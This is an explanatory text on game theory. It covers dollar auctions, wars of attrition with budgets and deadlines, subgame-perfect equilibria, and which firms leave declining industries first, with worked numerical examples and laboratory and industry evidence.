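Waniek and colleagues kept pure strategies and known budgets but made one bidder malicious, caring only about how much the other loses. With budgets of $2.50, an unsuspecting first bidder opens with O'Neill's 60 cents. The malicious bidder answers with 65 cents. The first bidder raises to $1.55, expecting that to end the bidding, but the malicious bidder jumps to $2.50 and wins the dollar. The first bidder loses $1.55, and the malicious bidder loses $1.50 after counting the dollar.

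This depends on the first bidder learning nothing from the 65-cent counterbid. In *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players*, Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues assume that each side knows how spiteful the other is. If both give the rival's loss at least as much weight as their own profit, they still escalate, and with these budgets they finish at $2.50 and $1.50. If both give it less weight, the auction usually ends after one bid.

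Without budgets, O'Neill's solution no longer applies, because it works backward from the last bid a player can afford. *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2010) proves that, in an auction that can go on forever, it is subgame-perfect for one player always to bid and the other always to stop. If the prize is worth more than the smallest bid, both players planning never to bid is not even a Nash equilibrium, because either could win the prize with that bid.

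### Fixed steps, jumps and unequal budgets

Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2006), in *Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition*, compare two kinds of alternating contest. In one, players can raise only by a fixed step, as in a war of attrition where each round costs a set amount. In the other, they can raise by any amount. The players may value the prize differently, and player 1 must exceed player 2's bid while player 2 only has to match player 1's. Dekel and colleagues say Leininger published versions of most of the results in 1991.

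With fixed steps and no budgets, there are many equilibria, including one in which the player who values the prize less is certain to win. Taking turns therefore doesn't guarantee a single equilibrium. The two-round game has only one because it also has a last round.

A budget limit can give the game the final stage it otherwise lacks. With fixed steps, if player 1 has $20 and player 2 has $15, player 1 wins immediately with a single step, even if the prize is worth $2.50 to player 1 and $100 to player 2. Once player 2 nears the $15 limit, player 1 can end the contest with one more step, so player 2 would stop just before that point. By the same reasoning, player 2 would also stop a step earlier, and so on back to the start. If the budgets are equal, player 2 wins, because matching player 1 is enough.

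Being able to jump helps the player who values the prize more. If neither player has a budget limit and their values differ by at least one unit, that player wins in every equilibrium and pays at most one unit. The player doesn't have to jump, because it is enough that they could make a single bid the other would not find worth matching.

When players can jump and also have budgets, either the budget or the value may decide the winner. Dekel and colleagues give an example with whole-dollar bids in which the prize is worth $10.50 to player 1, who has $20, and $13.50 to player 2, who has $15. Player 2 would win without budgets, but with them player 1 can win with a moderate opening bid. Dekel and colleagues say this bid is $3, but under their own rules it has to be $4. From $3, player 1 couldn't profitably answer a jump to $13, because bidding $14 would mean raising by $11 for a prize worth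 $10.50. From $4 the raise is $10, which is worth paying. Player 2 could then bid at most $15, and player 1 would need only $2 more to reach $16 and win.

### A challenger who can afford only so many fights

A limit on one side's money has a similar effect in a market. Osborne describes an incumbent firm and a challenger that can pay f to enter. In each of T periods, the incumbent first decides whether to fight or cooperate, and the challenger then stays or leaves for good. If the challenger stays, each firm loses F if the incumbent fights and earns C if it cooperates, where C is larger than both F and f. Both firms earn nothing in the period when the challenger leaves. The incumbent earns the monopoly profit M, which is more than 2C, in every later period.

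Take T = 3, with C = $4, F = $3, f = $1 and M = $10. Suppose first that the challenger can afford any number of fights. In period 3, a fight would make the challenger leave, but the incumbent would have no later period in which to earn monopoly profits. It would earn $0 by fighting and $4 by cooperating, so it cooperates. In period 2, the challenger would stay through a fight, losing $3 to earn $4 in period 3, so the incumbent gains nothing by fighting and cooperates. The same is true in period 1. The challenger therefore enters and earns $11 after paying the entry cost, and the incumbent earns $12.

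Now suppose the challenger can afford only T − 2 fights, which here means one. If the firms fought in period 1, a second fight forces the challenger out. The incumbent then gets nothing in period 2 and $10 in period 3, whereas cooperating would give it $4 in each period. It fights, because M is greater than 2C.

In period 1, the challenger can foresee this. If it stayed through a fight, it would lose $3 and then certainly exit, so it would leave at once. The incumbent would earn $20 by fighting and only $12 by cooperating, so it would fight. The challenger therefore doesn't enter, and the incumbent earns $30 without a fight. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, as Osborne's solution shows for any number of periods.

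With M = $7, the incumbent would cooperate after one fight, since $7 is less than $8. The challenger could then safely stay through the first fight, so the incumbent cooperates from the start and the challenger enters. At M = $8, the incumbent is indifferent after one fight, and both outcomes are possible. Similarly, in Blevins's exam question, a limit on how many times one player can fight decides the war only if the prize is worth more than two fights.

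The outcome also depends on how many fights the challenger can afford. If it could afford two instead of one, the incumbent would have to cooperate in the last period, and the challenger would enter, as it would with unlimited money. If it couldn't afford any, it would stay out even at M = $7, because the incumbent would earn $14 over the three periods by fighting in period 1 and only $12 by cooperating.

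All of this assumes that the incumbent knows how the challenger will behave in a price war. Benoit, whose work Osborne's exercise is based on, showed in *Financially Constrained Entry in a Game with Incomplete Information* (1984) that entry and price wars can occur when the incumbent doesn't know this.

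## When each side chooses how long to hold out

The rules so far have divided the fight into stages, but in a strike or price war either side can give up at any moment. To model this, each player chooses a quitting time, t₁ for player 1 and t₂ for player 2, counted in minutes from the start. Waiting costs each player $1 a minute until somebody quits. The remaining player then gets the prize, worth v₁ to player 1 and v₂ to player 2. If both quit at the same moment, each has an even chance of getting it.

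Player 1's payoff is −t₁ if player 1 quits first, v₁ − t₂ if player 2 quits first, and v₁/2 − t₁ if they quit together. Each player's loss from waiting equals the shorter of the two times, so a player who plans to stay for an hour loses nothing if the rival quits at once.

### The best reply to each quitting time

Suppose the prize is worth $10 to player 1. The table gives player 1's payoff against three of player 2's possible plans.

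| Player 2 plans to quit after | Player 1 quits at once | Player 1 quits at the same moment | Player 1 stays longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 minutes | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 13 minutes | 0 | −8 | −3 |

Player 1 could also stay for a while and quit before player 2 does, but that costs money and wins nothing, so it is always worse than quitting at once. This leaves three cases.

- If t₂ is less than v₁, player 1 should outlast player 2. Every time later than t₂ is equally good, because player 1 pays only for t₂ minutes.
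- If t₂ equals v₁, quitting at once and outlasting player 2 both bring 0, and both are best responses.
- If t₂ is more than v₁, player 1 should quit at once.

Now we can find the equilibria. The players can't quit at the same moment, because either could stay slightly longer and win the whole prize instead of half a chance of it. So one player quits first, and that player must quit at time 0, since quitting later costs more and wins no more. Quitting at time 0 is a best response only if the other player plans to stay for at least as many minutes as the prize is worth to the quitter in dollars. The other player gets the prize for nothing and has no reason to change. The pure-strategy Nash equilibria are therefore all the pairs with

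t₁ = 0 and t₂ ≥ v₁, or t₂ = 0 and t₁ ≥ v₂.

Let v₁ be $10 and v₂ be $6. In one group of equilibria, player 2 quits at once and player 1 plans to stay for at least 6 minutes. In the other, player 1 quits at once and player 2 plans to stay for at least 10 minutes. If player 2 planned to stay only 8 minutes, player 1 could wait that long and still gain $2. So the player who values the prize less has to plan to stay longer to win it. Staying 10 minutes would lose player 2 $4, but player 2 never has to do it because player 1 quits at once.

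Levin calls these equilibria efficient in the sense that neither player wastes money on fighting. The prize can still go to the player who values it less. When player 2 wins, the players together get $6 instead of $10.

When one player quits at once in equilibrium, the other must plan to stay for a minimum time that rises with the quitter's prize. If v₁ rises from $10 to $12, the pair in which player 1 quits at once and player 2 plans to stay 11 minutes stops being an equilibrium, but the same pair with 15 minutes remains one. Equilibria in which player 1 quits at once and equilibria in which player 2 does exist at any prizes, because the winner can always plan to stay longer. If a minute costs c dollars instead of $1, the minimum times are v₁/c for player 2 and v₂/c for player 1.

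Both outcomes depend on waiting being costly enough. *Nonlinear War of Attrition with Complete Information* allows the cost of time and the value of winning to follow almost any pattern, and finds these pure equilibria when winning after a long enough wait is worse than losing at once. If only the loser paid for waiting, winning would be worth $10 to player 1 however long it took, so no finite plan by player 2 would make player 1 leave.

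A pure-strategy equilibrium also depends on waiting being costly. Stańczak and Struski study a game in which both players earn money while they wait and the last to move pays a penalty. If both players fix their dates in advance, the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium. The player due to move first would rather move later, just before the other, and if both have chosen the same date, each would rather move slightly earlier.

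### If the times are fixed at the start

The credibility of these threats depends on whether the players can change their minds. Suppose first that each player writes a time in a sealed envelope and a referee enforces both. This is the same as a sealed-bid auction in which the higher bidder wins and both pay the lower bid.

Neither player makes a decision after sealing the envelope, so the only subgame is the whole game. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore subgame-perfect, including the one in which player 2 writes down 10 minutes for a $6 prize.

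Some real commitments are close to this. Stańczak and Struski cite retailers that schedule price changes ahead and manufacturers that book crews and parts for a shutdown. They also show that players will keep to their dates if changing them costs enough. In the war of attrition, a $10 charge for leaving early would be enough to hold player 2 to a 10-minute plan, since staying the full 10 minutes costs at most $10.

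### If players can reconsider

If either player can quit at any moment, a single quitting time is no longer a complete strategy. Even if player 1 plans to quit at time 0, the strategy must specify what player 1 would do if still in the game at minute 5, just as a strategy in the two-stage game must include a second-stage action after Q in the first stage.

Laraki, Solan and Vieille (2003), in *Continuous-time Games of Timing*, define a plan that gives, for every moment, the time at which the player would quit if nobody had quit by then. These times must be consistent, so a player who plans at minute 2 to quit at minute 10 must still plan at minute 9 to quit at minute 10.

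Each moment when both players are still in the game starts a subgame. But Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, report that theorists dispute whether subgames make sense in continuous time, where no moment has a next one. They argue that the idea works for timing games because the history is simple, consisting of who has stopped and when, plus whatever the players have learned about payoffs that vary at random.

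In one equilibrium, player 1 quits at once and player 2 plans to stay for 10 minutes. But if player 1 is still there at minute 9, player 2 is due to leave in a minute, so player 1 will stay and pay $1 to win $10. Player 2 can work this out and would rather leave now than pay another $1 and lose anyway. The same reasoning applies at every moment after the start, because player 1 then has less than 10 minutes to wait for a prize worth $10. Player 2 would leave at any of these moments, so player 1 should not quit at the start.

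A longer plan unravels too. Suppose player 2 plans to stay for 35 minutes.

1. At any moment after minute 25, player 1 would wait for the rest of the 35 minutes, so player 2 would leave.
2. Player 1 can therefore expect player 2 to leave just after minute 25, and would wait for that at any moment after minute 15. So player 2 would leave then as well.
3. The same argument takes the time back to minute 5, and then to the start.

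Each step takes 10 minutes, or v₁, off the plan, so every finite plan unravels eventually.

Levin uses a shorter version of the argument to rule out equilibria in which both players fight and one is certain to drop out at some time T, for example because that player's money runs out. That player is sure to lose and would do better to leave at the start. If player 1 has only $25 and player 2 has no limit, player 1 leaves at once, like the bidder with the smaller budget in the contest with fixed steps. Unlike in Blevins's exam question, this holds for any prize, because an extra instant of fighting costs almost nothing.

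In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, player 1 always plans to quit at once and player 2 plans never to quit. At any moment the game might reach, player 1 does best to quit because player 2 never will. Player 2 does best to stay because player 1 is about to quit, so staying another instant costs almost nothing and wins $6. The mirror image, in which player 1 never quits, is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and there are no others without randomising. These two correspond to (QQ, FF) and (FF, QQ), the only pure subgame-perfect equilibria of the basic two-stage game when c is below v.

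Randomising adds many more plans with the same outcome. In *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson point out that the player who expects to win can plan to leave at a low, steady rate instead of never leaving. If player 2 had a 5% chance of leaving in each minute, waiting a minute would cost player 1 $1 and add only about 50 cents in expected winnings, so player 1 would still leave at once. This can't happen when the game has separate stages, because a player who expects the rival to quit in a given stage does strictly better by fighting in that stage than by quitting with even a small probability.

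### Is any bid of at least v subgame-perfect?

Summaries of the war of attrition often say that it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium for one player to bid zero and the other to bid at least v. Here v must be the prize's value to the player who bids zero. If the prize is worth $10 to player 1 and $6 to player 2, a bid of $6 by player 2 is not even part of a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 could outlast it and gain $4.

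With that correction, the statement is true of sealed bids, though there it means only that the pair is a Nash equilibrium. It is false for players who can reconsider, because every finite bid unravels. It is still a subgame-perfect outcome for one player to leave at once and the other to pay nothing, but the plans that support it are "never quit" and "always quit". The statement may be enough for someone who wants to know only who can win, but not for a student whose exam asks for complete plans.

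Specialists have had trouble with the same distinction. Steg (2022), in *On identifying subgame-perfect equilibrium outcomes for timing games*, gives simple examples in which a published method for finding these outcomes gives wrong results because it does not fully apply the requirements of subgame perfection. *Mixed Markov-Perfect Equilibria in the Continuous-Time War of Attrition* (2024) discusses games whose payoffs change randomly over time. Mathematicians had proved that such games always have a Nash equilibrium, but the equilibria they constructed typically depend on a threat that one player would not carry out.

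### All the Nash outcomes

Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson found every Nash equilibrium outcome for a large class of these games, including games with unequal players. Time runs from 0 to 1 for convenience, since an infinite fight can be rescaled to length 1. Nava (2012), in *Dynamic Wars of Attrition*, restates the model with L(t) as a player's payoff from losing by quitting first at time t, W(t) as the payoff from winning when the rival quits at t, and T(t) as the payoff from a tie. In this notation, a game is a war of attrition if L falls over time and W(t) is above L(t) at every time between the start and the end. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson also assume that L and W change continuously with time, and that winning is better than tying at every time before the end.

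The assumptions allow any value for E, the payoff a player gets if nobody has quit by the end. It could be a share of the prize, a penalty, or the value of a further game between the players.

In one kind of equilibrium, both players wait until the end. This is possible when each player's payoff from doing so, E, is higher than the payoff from quitting at the start, L(0). In another kind, one player quits at once. This is possible when that player's L(0) is at least as high as E, or at least as high as W(t) for some t, because the rival can then plan to stay so long that outlasting the rival isn't worth it. At least one of these two kinds always exists. Some games, mostly those that are symmetric or have no last date, also have equilibria in which both players quit at random times.

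Only equilibria in which a player is sure to quit at the start can fail to be subgame-perfect. In the others, play has some chance of reaching every moment before the end, so a player with a bad plan for any of those moments could raise their expected payoff by changing it, which is impossible in an equilibrium.

### What happens if nobody ever quits

E matters a great deal. Suppose again that the prize is worth $10 to player 1 and $6 to player 2 and that waiting costs each of them $1 a minute, but now a coin toss awards the prize if both are still there at a deadline of D minutes. E is then 5 − D for player 1 and 3 − D for player 2.

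| Deadline | Nash equilibrium outcomes | Subgame-perfect outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| under 3 minutes | both stay to the end | both stay to the end |
| 3 to 5 minutes | player 2 quits at once | player 2 quits at once |
| over 5 minutes | either player quits at once | player 2 quits at once |
| none | either player quits at once | either player quits at once |

(The table leaves out deadlines of exactly 3 and 5 minutes, where ties occur. The last row also leaves out equilibria with randomised quitting times, which don't exist in the other rows.)

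With a deadline of 12 minutes, player 2 can win in a Nash equilibrium by planning to stay to the end. Player 1 would lose $7 by staying too, so player 1 quits at once. At minute 8, however, staying to the end would cost another $4, which is less than the $5 that the coin toss is worth to player 1, so player 1 stays whatever player 2 does. Player 2 leaves because the toss is worth only $3 to them. Player 1 is willing to stay to the end regardless of the other's plan from minute 7, and player 2 only from minute 9, so player 2 always gives way between those times. Before minute 7, player 1 has to wait at most about 7 minutes to win $10, so player 1 stays from the start and player 2 leaves at once.

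Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson's theorem on subgame perfection generalises this. When no equilibrium with random quitting times exists, the player who quits at the start can't be the first for whom staying to the end becomes worthwhile.

If neither player gets the prize at the deadline, it is never worthwhile for a player to stay to the end if the rival does too. In that case, either player can win in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, however unequal the prizes are.

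The coin toss has the same effect when the deadline is 1,000 minutes away, but with no deadline player 2 can win again. People are unlikely to behave so differently in the two cases. The argument for the 1,000-minute game needs about a hundred steps, and player 2 has to trust player 1 to follow all of them. The volunteering experiment already gave reason to doubt that players see such a solution as the obvious one.

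When a fight has no last date, the modeller has to decide what payoff each side gets if neither ever quits. Riedel and Steg say that whether a natural payoff exists depends on the model, while Laraki and colleagues set it to zero by convention after adjusting the other payoffs for costs already incurred. In the room with a meter running at $1 a minute, staying for ever against a rival who never leaves costs an unlimited amount, so the plan never to quit works as a threat whatever the prize.

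### Compared with the two-stage game

As in the basic two-stage game, one player gives way at once in each pure equilibrium, and no fight takes place. The players must behave differently even if their prizes and costs are identical, and the payoffs don't determine which of them concedes. Gieczewski (2023) observes in *Evolving Wars of Attrition* that the classic model with known prizes and costs therefore doesn't predict who should win. Immediate concession can also occur in larger groups. In Levin's notes, five players compete for two prizes, and three of them may leave at the start because they expect the other two to stay for a long time.

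In the coin-toss game, the last stage produces both the thresholds at v/4 and v/2 and the stronger player's certain win when the costs lie on opposite sides of v/2. In continuous time, the deadline restores both effects, with thresholds at half of each player's prize.

The extra equilibrium (QF, FQ) at c ≥ v arises instead because a player must commit to a whole fight to reach the next stage. A player who can quit at any moment never has to commit to one. If player 1 were sure to win from minute 10 onwards, player 1 would stay in at minute 9 and, by the unravelling argument, at every earlier minute too.

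## Which firm leaves a declining industry first

The deadline in the last section, a coin toss after D minutes, was arbitrary. A shrinking market has a natural deadline, because eventually even a firm with no rivals would lose money. *Exit* (Ghemawat and Nalebuff, 1985) models such a market with two firms that have the same unit cost but different sizes. The game has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the larger firm leaves first.

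### Fixed capacity and falling demand

In Osborne's version, time runs in periods, and in each period the firms choose simultaneously whether to stay or leave. A firm that stays produces at full capacity, and a firm that leaves cannot come back. Coate and Kleit (1989), in *Antitrust Policy for Declining Industries*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, explain that the full-capacity rule is a simple way to represent economies of scale and the no-return rule is a way to represent sunk costs.

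Suppose the price minus the unit cost is 8.5 − t − Q dollars, where t is the period and Q is the firms' total output. The large firm has a capacity of 3 units and the small firm a capacity of 1. While both are in the market, Q is 4, so each unit earns $0.50 in period 4 and loses $0.50 in period 5.

| Period | Large firm, both in | Small firm, both in | Large firm alone | Small firm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
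| 4 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 3.50 |
| 5 | −1.50 | −0.50 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 6 | −4.50 | −1.50 | −1.50 | 1.50 |
| 7 | −7.50 | −2.50 | −4.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | −10.50 | −3.50 | −7.50 | −0.50 |

While both firms are in the market, each covers its costs through period 4. Alone, the large firm would cover its costs through period 5 and the small firm through period 7. The small firm can last longer because it produces less and so gets a higher price for each unit.

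We solve the game from the end.

1. From period 8 on, neither firm stays, since each would lose money even alone.
2. In periods 6 and 7, the large firm would lose money with or without a rival, so it leaves if it is still there. The small firm stays and earns 1.50 + 0.50 = $2 over the two periods.
3. In period 5, the small firm therefore has $2 to look forward to and the large firm has nothing. The table below gives the payoffs from period 5 onward, with the large firm's first.

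| Period 5 | Small firm stays | Small firm leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Large firm stays** | −1.50, 1.50 | 1.50, 0 |
| **Large firm leaves** | 0, 4.50 | 0, 0 |

If both stay, the small firm loses $0.50 now and earns $2 later. It does better by staying whatever the large firm does, so the large firm leaves.

4. In periods 1 to 4, both firms make money side by side, so both stay.

In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the large firm leaves in period 5 and the small firm stays through period 7. The small firm has the same advantage as the lower-cost player in the coin-toss game, who would fight in stage 2 whatever the rival did.

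### A threat to stay in period 6

The game also has a Nash equilibrium in which the small firm leaves first. Suppose the large firm plans to stay through period 6 as long as the small firm stays. If the small firm stayed, it would lose $0.50 in period 5 and $1.50 in period 6, and then earn only $0.50 in period 7, so it does better to leave in period 5. The large firm then earns $1.50 as the only firm in period 5 and leaves in period 6.

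The large firm's threat to stay has to cover period 6, because if it planned to stay only through period 5, the small firm would accept the $0.50 loss to get the $2. But in period 6 the large firm would lose $4.50 if its rival stayed, and $1.50 even if its rival left that period. It would never carry out the threat, so the equilibrium is not subgame-perfect.

Only one equilibrium survives because the large firm's plan fails whatever the small firm does, unlike a plan to fight in stage 2 of the basic game. This argument requires a date after which staying is certain to lose money. There is no such date when demand moves at random, because demand can always recover. *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (2022) uses a duopoly model of this kind, based on work by Murto.

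### How small the small firm has to be

Osborne's condition for a unique equilibrium is that, in the last period when the large firm could cover its costs alone, the small firm would lose less by sharing the market than it would earn in total by operating alone afterwards. In the example, the loss is $0.50 and the later earnings are $2. If the small firm is willing to stay in that period, it is also willing to stay in earlier ones, because the losses from sharing are smaller and it has more to gain.

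We can find the threshold by keeping the large firm's capacity at 3 and raising the small firm's. With a capacity of k between 1 and 1.5, the small firm loses k − 0.5 dollars per unit in period 5, then earns 2.5 − k per unit in period 6 and 1.5 − k in period 7. The loss equals the total later earnings when k is 1.5, half the large firm's capacity.

When k is above 1.5, either firm may leave first. If k is 1.8, the small firm would lose $1.30 a unit by sharing the market in period 5 and would earn only $0.70 a unit afterwards, so it will stay in period 5 only if it expects the large firm to leave. Period 5 therefore has two equilibria, one in which the small firm stays and one in which the large firm stays. The firms already lose $0.30 a unit by sharing the market in period 4, and whichever firm expects to win period 5 is willing to bear that loss, so the other firm leaves in period 4.

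The condition arises partly because the model divides time into long periods. If the firms could reconsider every week, the last shared week would cost the small firm very little compared with the profits that followed, and a much smaller difference in size would determine which firm leaves first. The 1985 result has no such condition. Coate and Kleit report that with more than two firms, the largest leaves first and the smallest last.

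### If the small firm cannot borrow

In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the large firm leaves because the small firm could bear a loss of $0.50, although the small firm never loses money. Suppose instead that a bank would close the small firm after any loss. The small firm would then stay in period 5 only if it expected the large firm to leave. The large firm would still gain nothing by staying if the small firm stayed, since the market is worthless to the large firm from period 6, so either firm could be the first to leave.

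A debt limit can reverse the order in which the firms leave. In one of Osborne's exercises, the price in period t is 100 − t − Q, or zero if that is negative, where Q is total output. The unit cost is $10, and the firms' capacities are 40 and 20. Together, both firms cover their costs through period 30. Alone, the large firm would do so through period 50 and the small firm through period 70. With no limit on debt, the large firm leaves in period 31. If the small firm can't borrow at all, the large firm would lose $40 by sharing the market in period 31 and then earn $6,840 on its own. It therefore stays whatever the small firm does, and the small firm leaves.

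By Osborne's test, the original order would return if the small firm had enough credit to hold out for ten periods, which means carrying a debt of $1,100. Osborne supposes that the small firm stays for as long as it can afford to, and checks whether the large firm would lose overall by waiting for it to go. The large firm would lose $2,200 in periods 31 to 40 and then earn $1,800, so it would rather leave at the start.

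This isn't enough for subgame perfection, because the large firm can reconsider in later periods. If both firms are still there in period 40, most of the large firm's losses are sunk. Sharing the market for one more period would cost it $400, and it would then earn $1,800. It would therefore stay, and the small firm would do better to leave before taking that period's loss. The same reasoning applies in every period back to 31, so the small firm leaves first after all. For the large firm to leave first, the small firm must be able to last until about period 45, when the large firm's remaining profits no longer cover the loss from sharing the market for another period. Lasting that long takes a debt of roughly $2,000.

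### A large firm with lower costs

Equal unit costs are a strong assumption, since large plants often produce more cheaply. Ghemawat and Nalebuff showed in 1985 that strong enough economies of scale reverse the order of exit, though their numerical examples suggested that the larger firm's cost advantage might have to be "surprisingly substantial."

In the example with capacities of 3 and 1, suppose the large firm's unit cost is d dollars lower than the small firm's. We can find how large d must be.

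| Cost advantage d | Who leaves first in a subgame-perfect equilibrium |
|---|---|
| below 0.50 | the large firm, in period 5 |
| 0.50 to 1.50 | either the small firm, in period 5, or the large firm, in period 6 |
| above 1.50 | the small firm, in period 5 |

(The table leaves out the exact thresholds, where ties occur.)

Between the two thresholds, the large firm makes a profit in period 5 even if the small firm stays, so it stays. In period 6, either firm could make a profit alone, but neither can if both stay. If the small firm expects the large firm to leave in period 6, it accepts a loss of $0.50 in period 5 to earn $2 afterwards. Otherwise, it leaves in period 5.

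If the large firm's unit cost is more than $1.50 below the small firm's, it also makes money in period 6 while both firms are in the market. The small firm would have to lose $0.50 and then $1.50 to reach period 7, where it could earn at most $0.50. If the small firm's unit cost is $10, the large firm, at three times its size, needs a unit cost more than 15% lower to be sure of outlasting it.

Economists who build larger models of entry and exit often meet the middle case and have to choose an equilibrium. *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* (2026) considers two firms with different technologies, each of which would profit alone but lose money if both stayed. In equilibrium, either firm may leave, or both may randomise. The paper selects equilibria in which the better firm never leaves while the worse one stays, partly because more profitable firms survive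 more often in the data. That is a reasonable guide to what firms do, but it means the model assumes which firm leaves first.

### Closing one unit at a time

A firm with several plants can cut production without stopping it entirely. Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1990), in *The Devolution of Declining Industries*, let firms reduce capacity gradually. The model again has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the firms differ only in size, the large one cuts first and keeps cutting until it is as small as its rival, and from then on they shrink together.

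The large firm shrinks first because closing a unit raises the price of the remaining units' output, and the large firm has more units remaining. Suppose the large firm in the example can close its three units separately, and take each period by itself. In period 3 it earns 3 × 1.50 = $4.50 with three units and 2 × 2.50 = $5 with two, so it closes one. In period 5 it earns $1 with two units and $1.50 with one, so it closes another. The small firm would get nothing from closing its only unit, since it would have no output left to sell at the higher price.

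Both firms now have one unit, and both still make money in period 6. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the large firm had already left by then. In period 7 the market can support only one unit, and size no longer helps determine which firm leaves.

The same reasoning applies to a company that owns several plants, but the prediction is weaker when the plants differ. *Exit with Multiplant Firms* (Whinston, 1988) found that no natural generalisation of the 1985 result holds for companies with several plants. Coate and Kleit explain that if all plants are alike, a company with two plants closes at least one before a company with a single plant leaves. When plants differ in size, there can be several equilibria, and the largest firm need not be the first to cut capacity.

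This can leave less efficient plants open. Coate and Kleit imagine ten plants of equal size, five belonging to one company and the others to five separate firms, one of which has higher costs than everyone else. If the difference in costs is modest, the big company closes one of its own efficient plants instead of waiting for the high-cost firm to leave. It could avoid this by buying the high-cost firm and closing its plant, and they conclude that regulators should be more lenient towards mergers in declining industries.

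### Students playing the two firms

Real industries rarely have two firms with equal costs and a known rate of decline. Erlei and Springmann (2006), in *Small is Successful!?*, created these conditions in a laboratory at a German university. The large firm had a capacity of 17 and the small one 10, and each unit of capacity cost 6 per period. Forty participants played the basic version. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the large firm leaves in period 4 and the small firm in period 11.

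The small firm left in period 11 in 187 of 200 cases, and the large firm left in period 4 in 156 cases. Another 32 large firms stayed until period 5 or 6, which Erlei and Springmann interpret as attempts to reverse the order. These results strongly support the 1985 prediction, more so than we might expect from the volunteering experiment. The steady fall in demand probably made the large firm's weakness easier to see.

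The same participants also played a version with credit limits, which capped a firm's accumulated losses at 14 if it was small and 75 if it was large. This version has several subgame-perfect equilibria, and either firm may leave first. Almost all the small firms left in a period that fits one of these equilibria, but which one they reached depended on the session. The small firm lasted until period 11 in only 15% of cases when participants had already played the basic version, compared with 59% when they played the credit-limit version first. Erlei and Springmann suggest that players who had been at a disadvantage in the basic version wanted to catch up, which would mean that a motive outside the payoffs influenced which equilibrium they reached.

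Another 40 participants could reduce their capacity gradually, as in the 1990 model. In equilibrium, both firms would produce 10 units in the first period. The large firms averaged 13.7 and took about four periods to come down to the predicted level. After that, large and small firms shrank at about the same rate. About a quarter of the firms left earlier than the model allows, usually after a rival had produced too much.

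### Chemicals and steel castings

Lieberman (1990), in *Exit from Declining Industries*, studied data on 30 chemical products. Small plants closed at higher rates than large ones, and most of the firms that left were small, which is the opposite of the order in the 1985 model. But among plants of the same size, those belonging to large companies with several plants were more likely to close, as the 1990 model predicts.

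The first finding is compatible with the 1985 result, which assumes equal unit costs. Small chemical plants may well have had higher unit costs, and in the model a large enough cost difference reverses the order of exit. But predictions of exit based on size alone would often have been wrong for these products.

Evidence from British steel castings fits less well with the argument about debt, in which the firm that cannot bear losses leaves first. Baden-Fuller (1989), in *Exit from Declining Industries and the Case of Steel Castings*, studied plant closures between 1979 and 1983. According to Erlei and Springmann's summary, diversified and financially strong firms were more likely to close plants. Baden-Fuller attributes this to conflicts of interest among owners, managers and creditors, which can make it harder for an undiversified firm to close an unprofitable plant. The models leave out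 these conflicts because they treat each firm as a single player who cares only about profit.

### American cinemas in the 1950s

The most detailed study is Takahashi's *Estimating a War of Attrition* (2015), which examines how cinemas closed as television spread. Cinemas suit the all-or-nothing model because almost all had one screen and couldn't reduce their capacity. Takahashi estimated that competition between them delayed exits by an average of 2.7 years.

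Takahashi's 2013 version covers 2,606 US counties with ten cinemas or fewer, which had 9,768 cinemas in 1949. By 1955, 1,836 had closed. The share that closed was 9.5% where a cinema had no local rival, 13.7% where it had one and 15.1% where it had two. Households bought televisions much faster in some counties than in others, which allowed Takahashi to separate the effect of falling demand from that of competition.

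In Takahashi's model, adapted from work by Fudenberg and Tirole, each cinema knows what it would gain by closing but not what its rivals would gain. A cinema that is losing money may therefore stay open, hoping that a rival is about to close. The model has only one symmetric equilibrium, in which cinemas leave in order of their fixed costs, highest first, as the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains.

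Takahashi measured the 2.7-year delay against the closing dates that a regulator would choose to maximise the cinemas' combined profit. A regulator would close some cinemas while they were still covering their costs, because their customers would go to the others. Competing cinemas have no reason to close that early, and this accounts for 96.3% of the delay. The other 3.7%, or about five weeks, comes from cinemas that stayed open at a loss to see whether a rival would leave first. In counties with two cinemas, this took about eight weeks. So most of the delay is not a war of attrition in the sense of the two-stage game, where both players lose by fighting on.

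Falling demand shortened the wars of attrition between cinemas because the gain from outlasting a rival shrank every month. When Takahashi simulated the model with television ownership fixed at its initial level, the delay from waiting out a rival rose from about eight weeks to 1.8 years in counties with two cinemas.

The study doesn't test whether large firms leave first. Data on the number of seats were often missing, so Takahashi treated cinemas as alike except for their hidden exit values. The comparison case without hidden information may have several equilibria, so Takahashi chose the one in which the cinema with the most to gain from closing leaves first.

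Laboratory evidence supports that choice. In *War of attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2008) ran 3,800 contests based on the same Fudenberg and Tirole model. The less efficient firm tended to leave first, and the exit times were close to the model's predictions.

### Japanese cement

*Are Losers Picked?*, a later study of Japan's cement industry in the *Journal of Industrial Economics*, reports that less efficient firms were no more likely to cut capacity than efficient ones. Within a firm that owned several plants, however, the less efficient plants were more likely to shrink. This is roughly what Coate and Kleit's ten-plant example would lead us to expect, because a company can choose to cut its own worst plant, but nothing ensures that the worst company leaves first.

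In *Horizontal mergers and divestment dynamics in a sunset industry*, Nishiwaki (2016) tested the effect of mergers on the same industry. Merged firms cut their capacity more actively, as the 1990 model implies, because a merged firm earns the higher price on more output. Nishiwaki estimated that total welfare rose as a result, although consumers lost. The welfare gain gives some support to Coate and Kleit's case for leniency.

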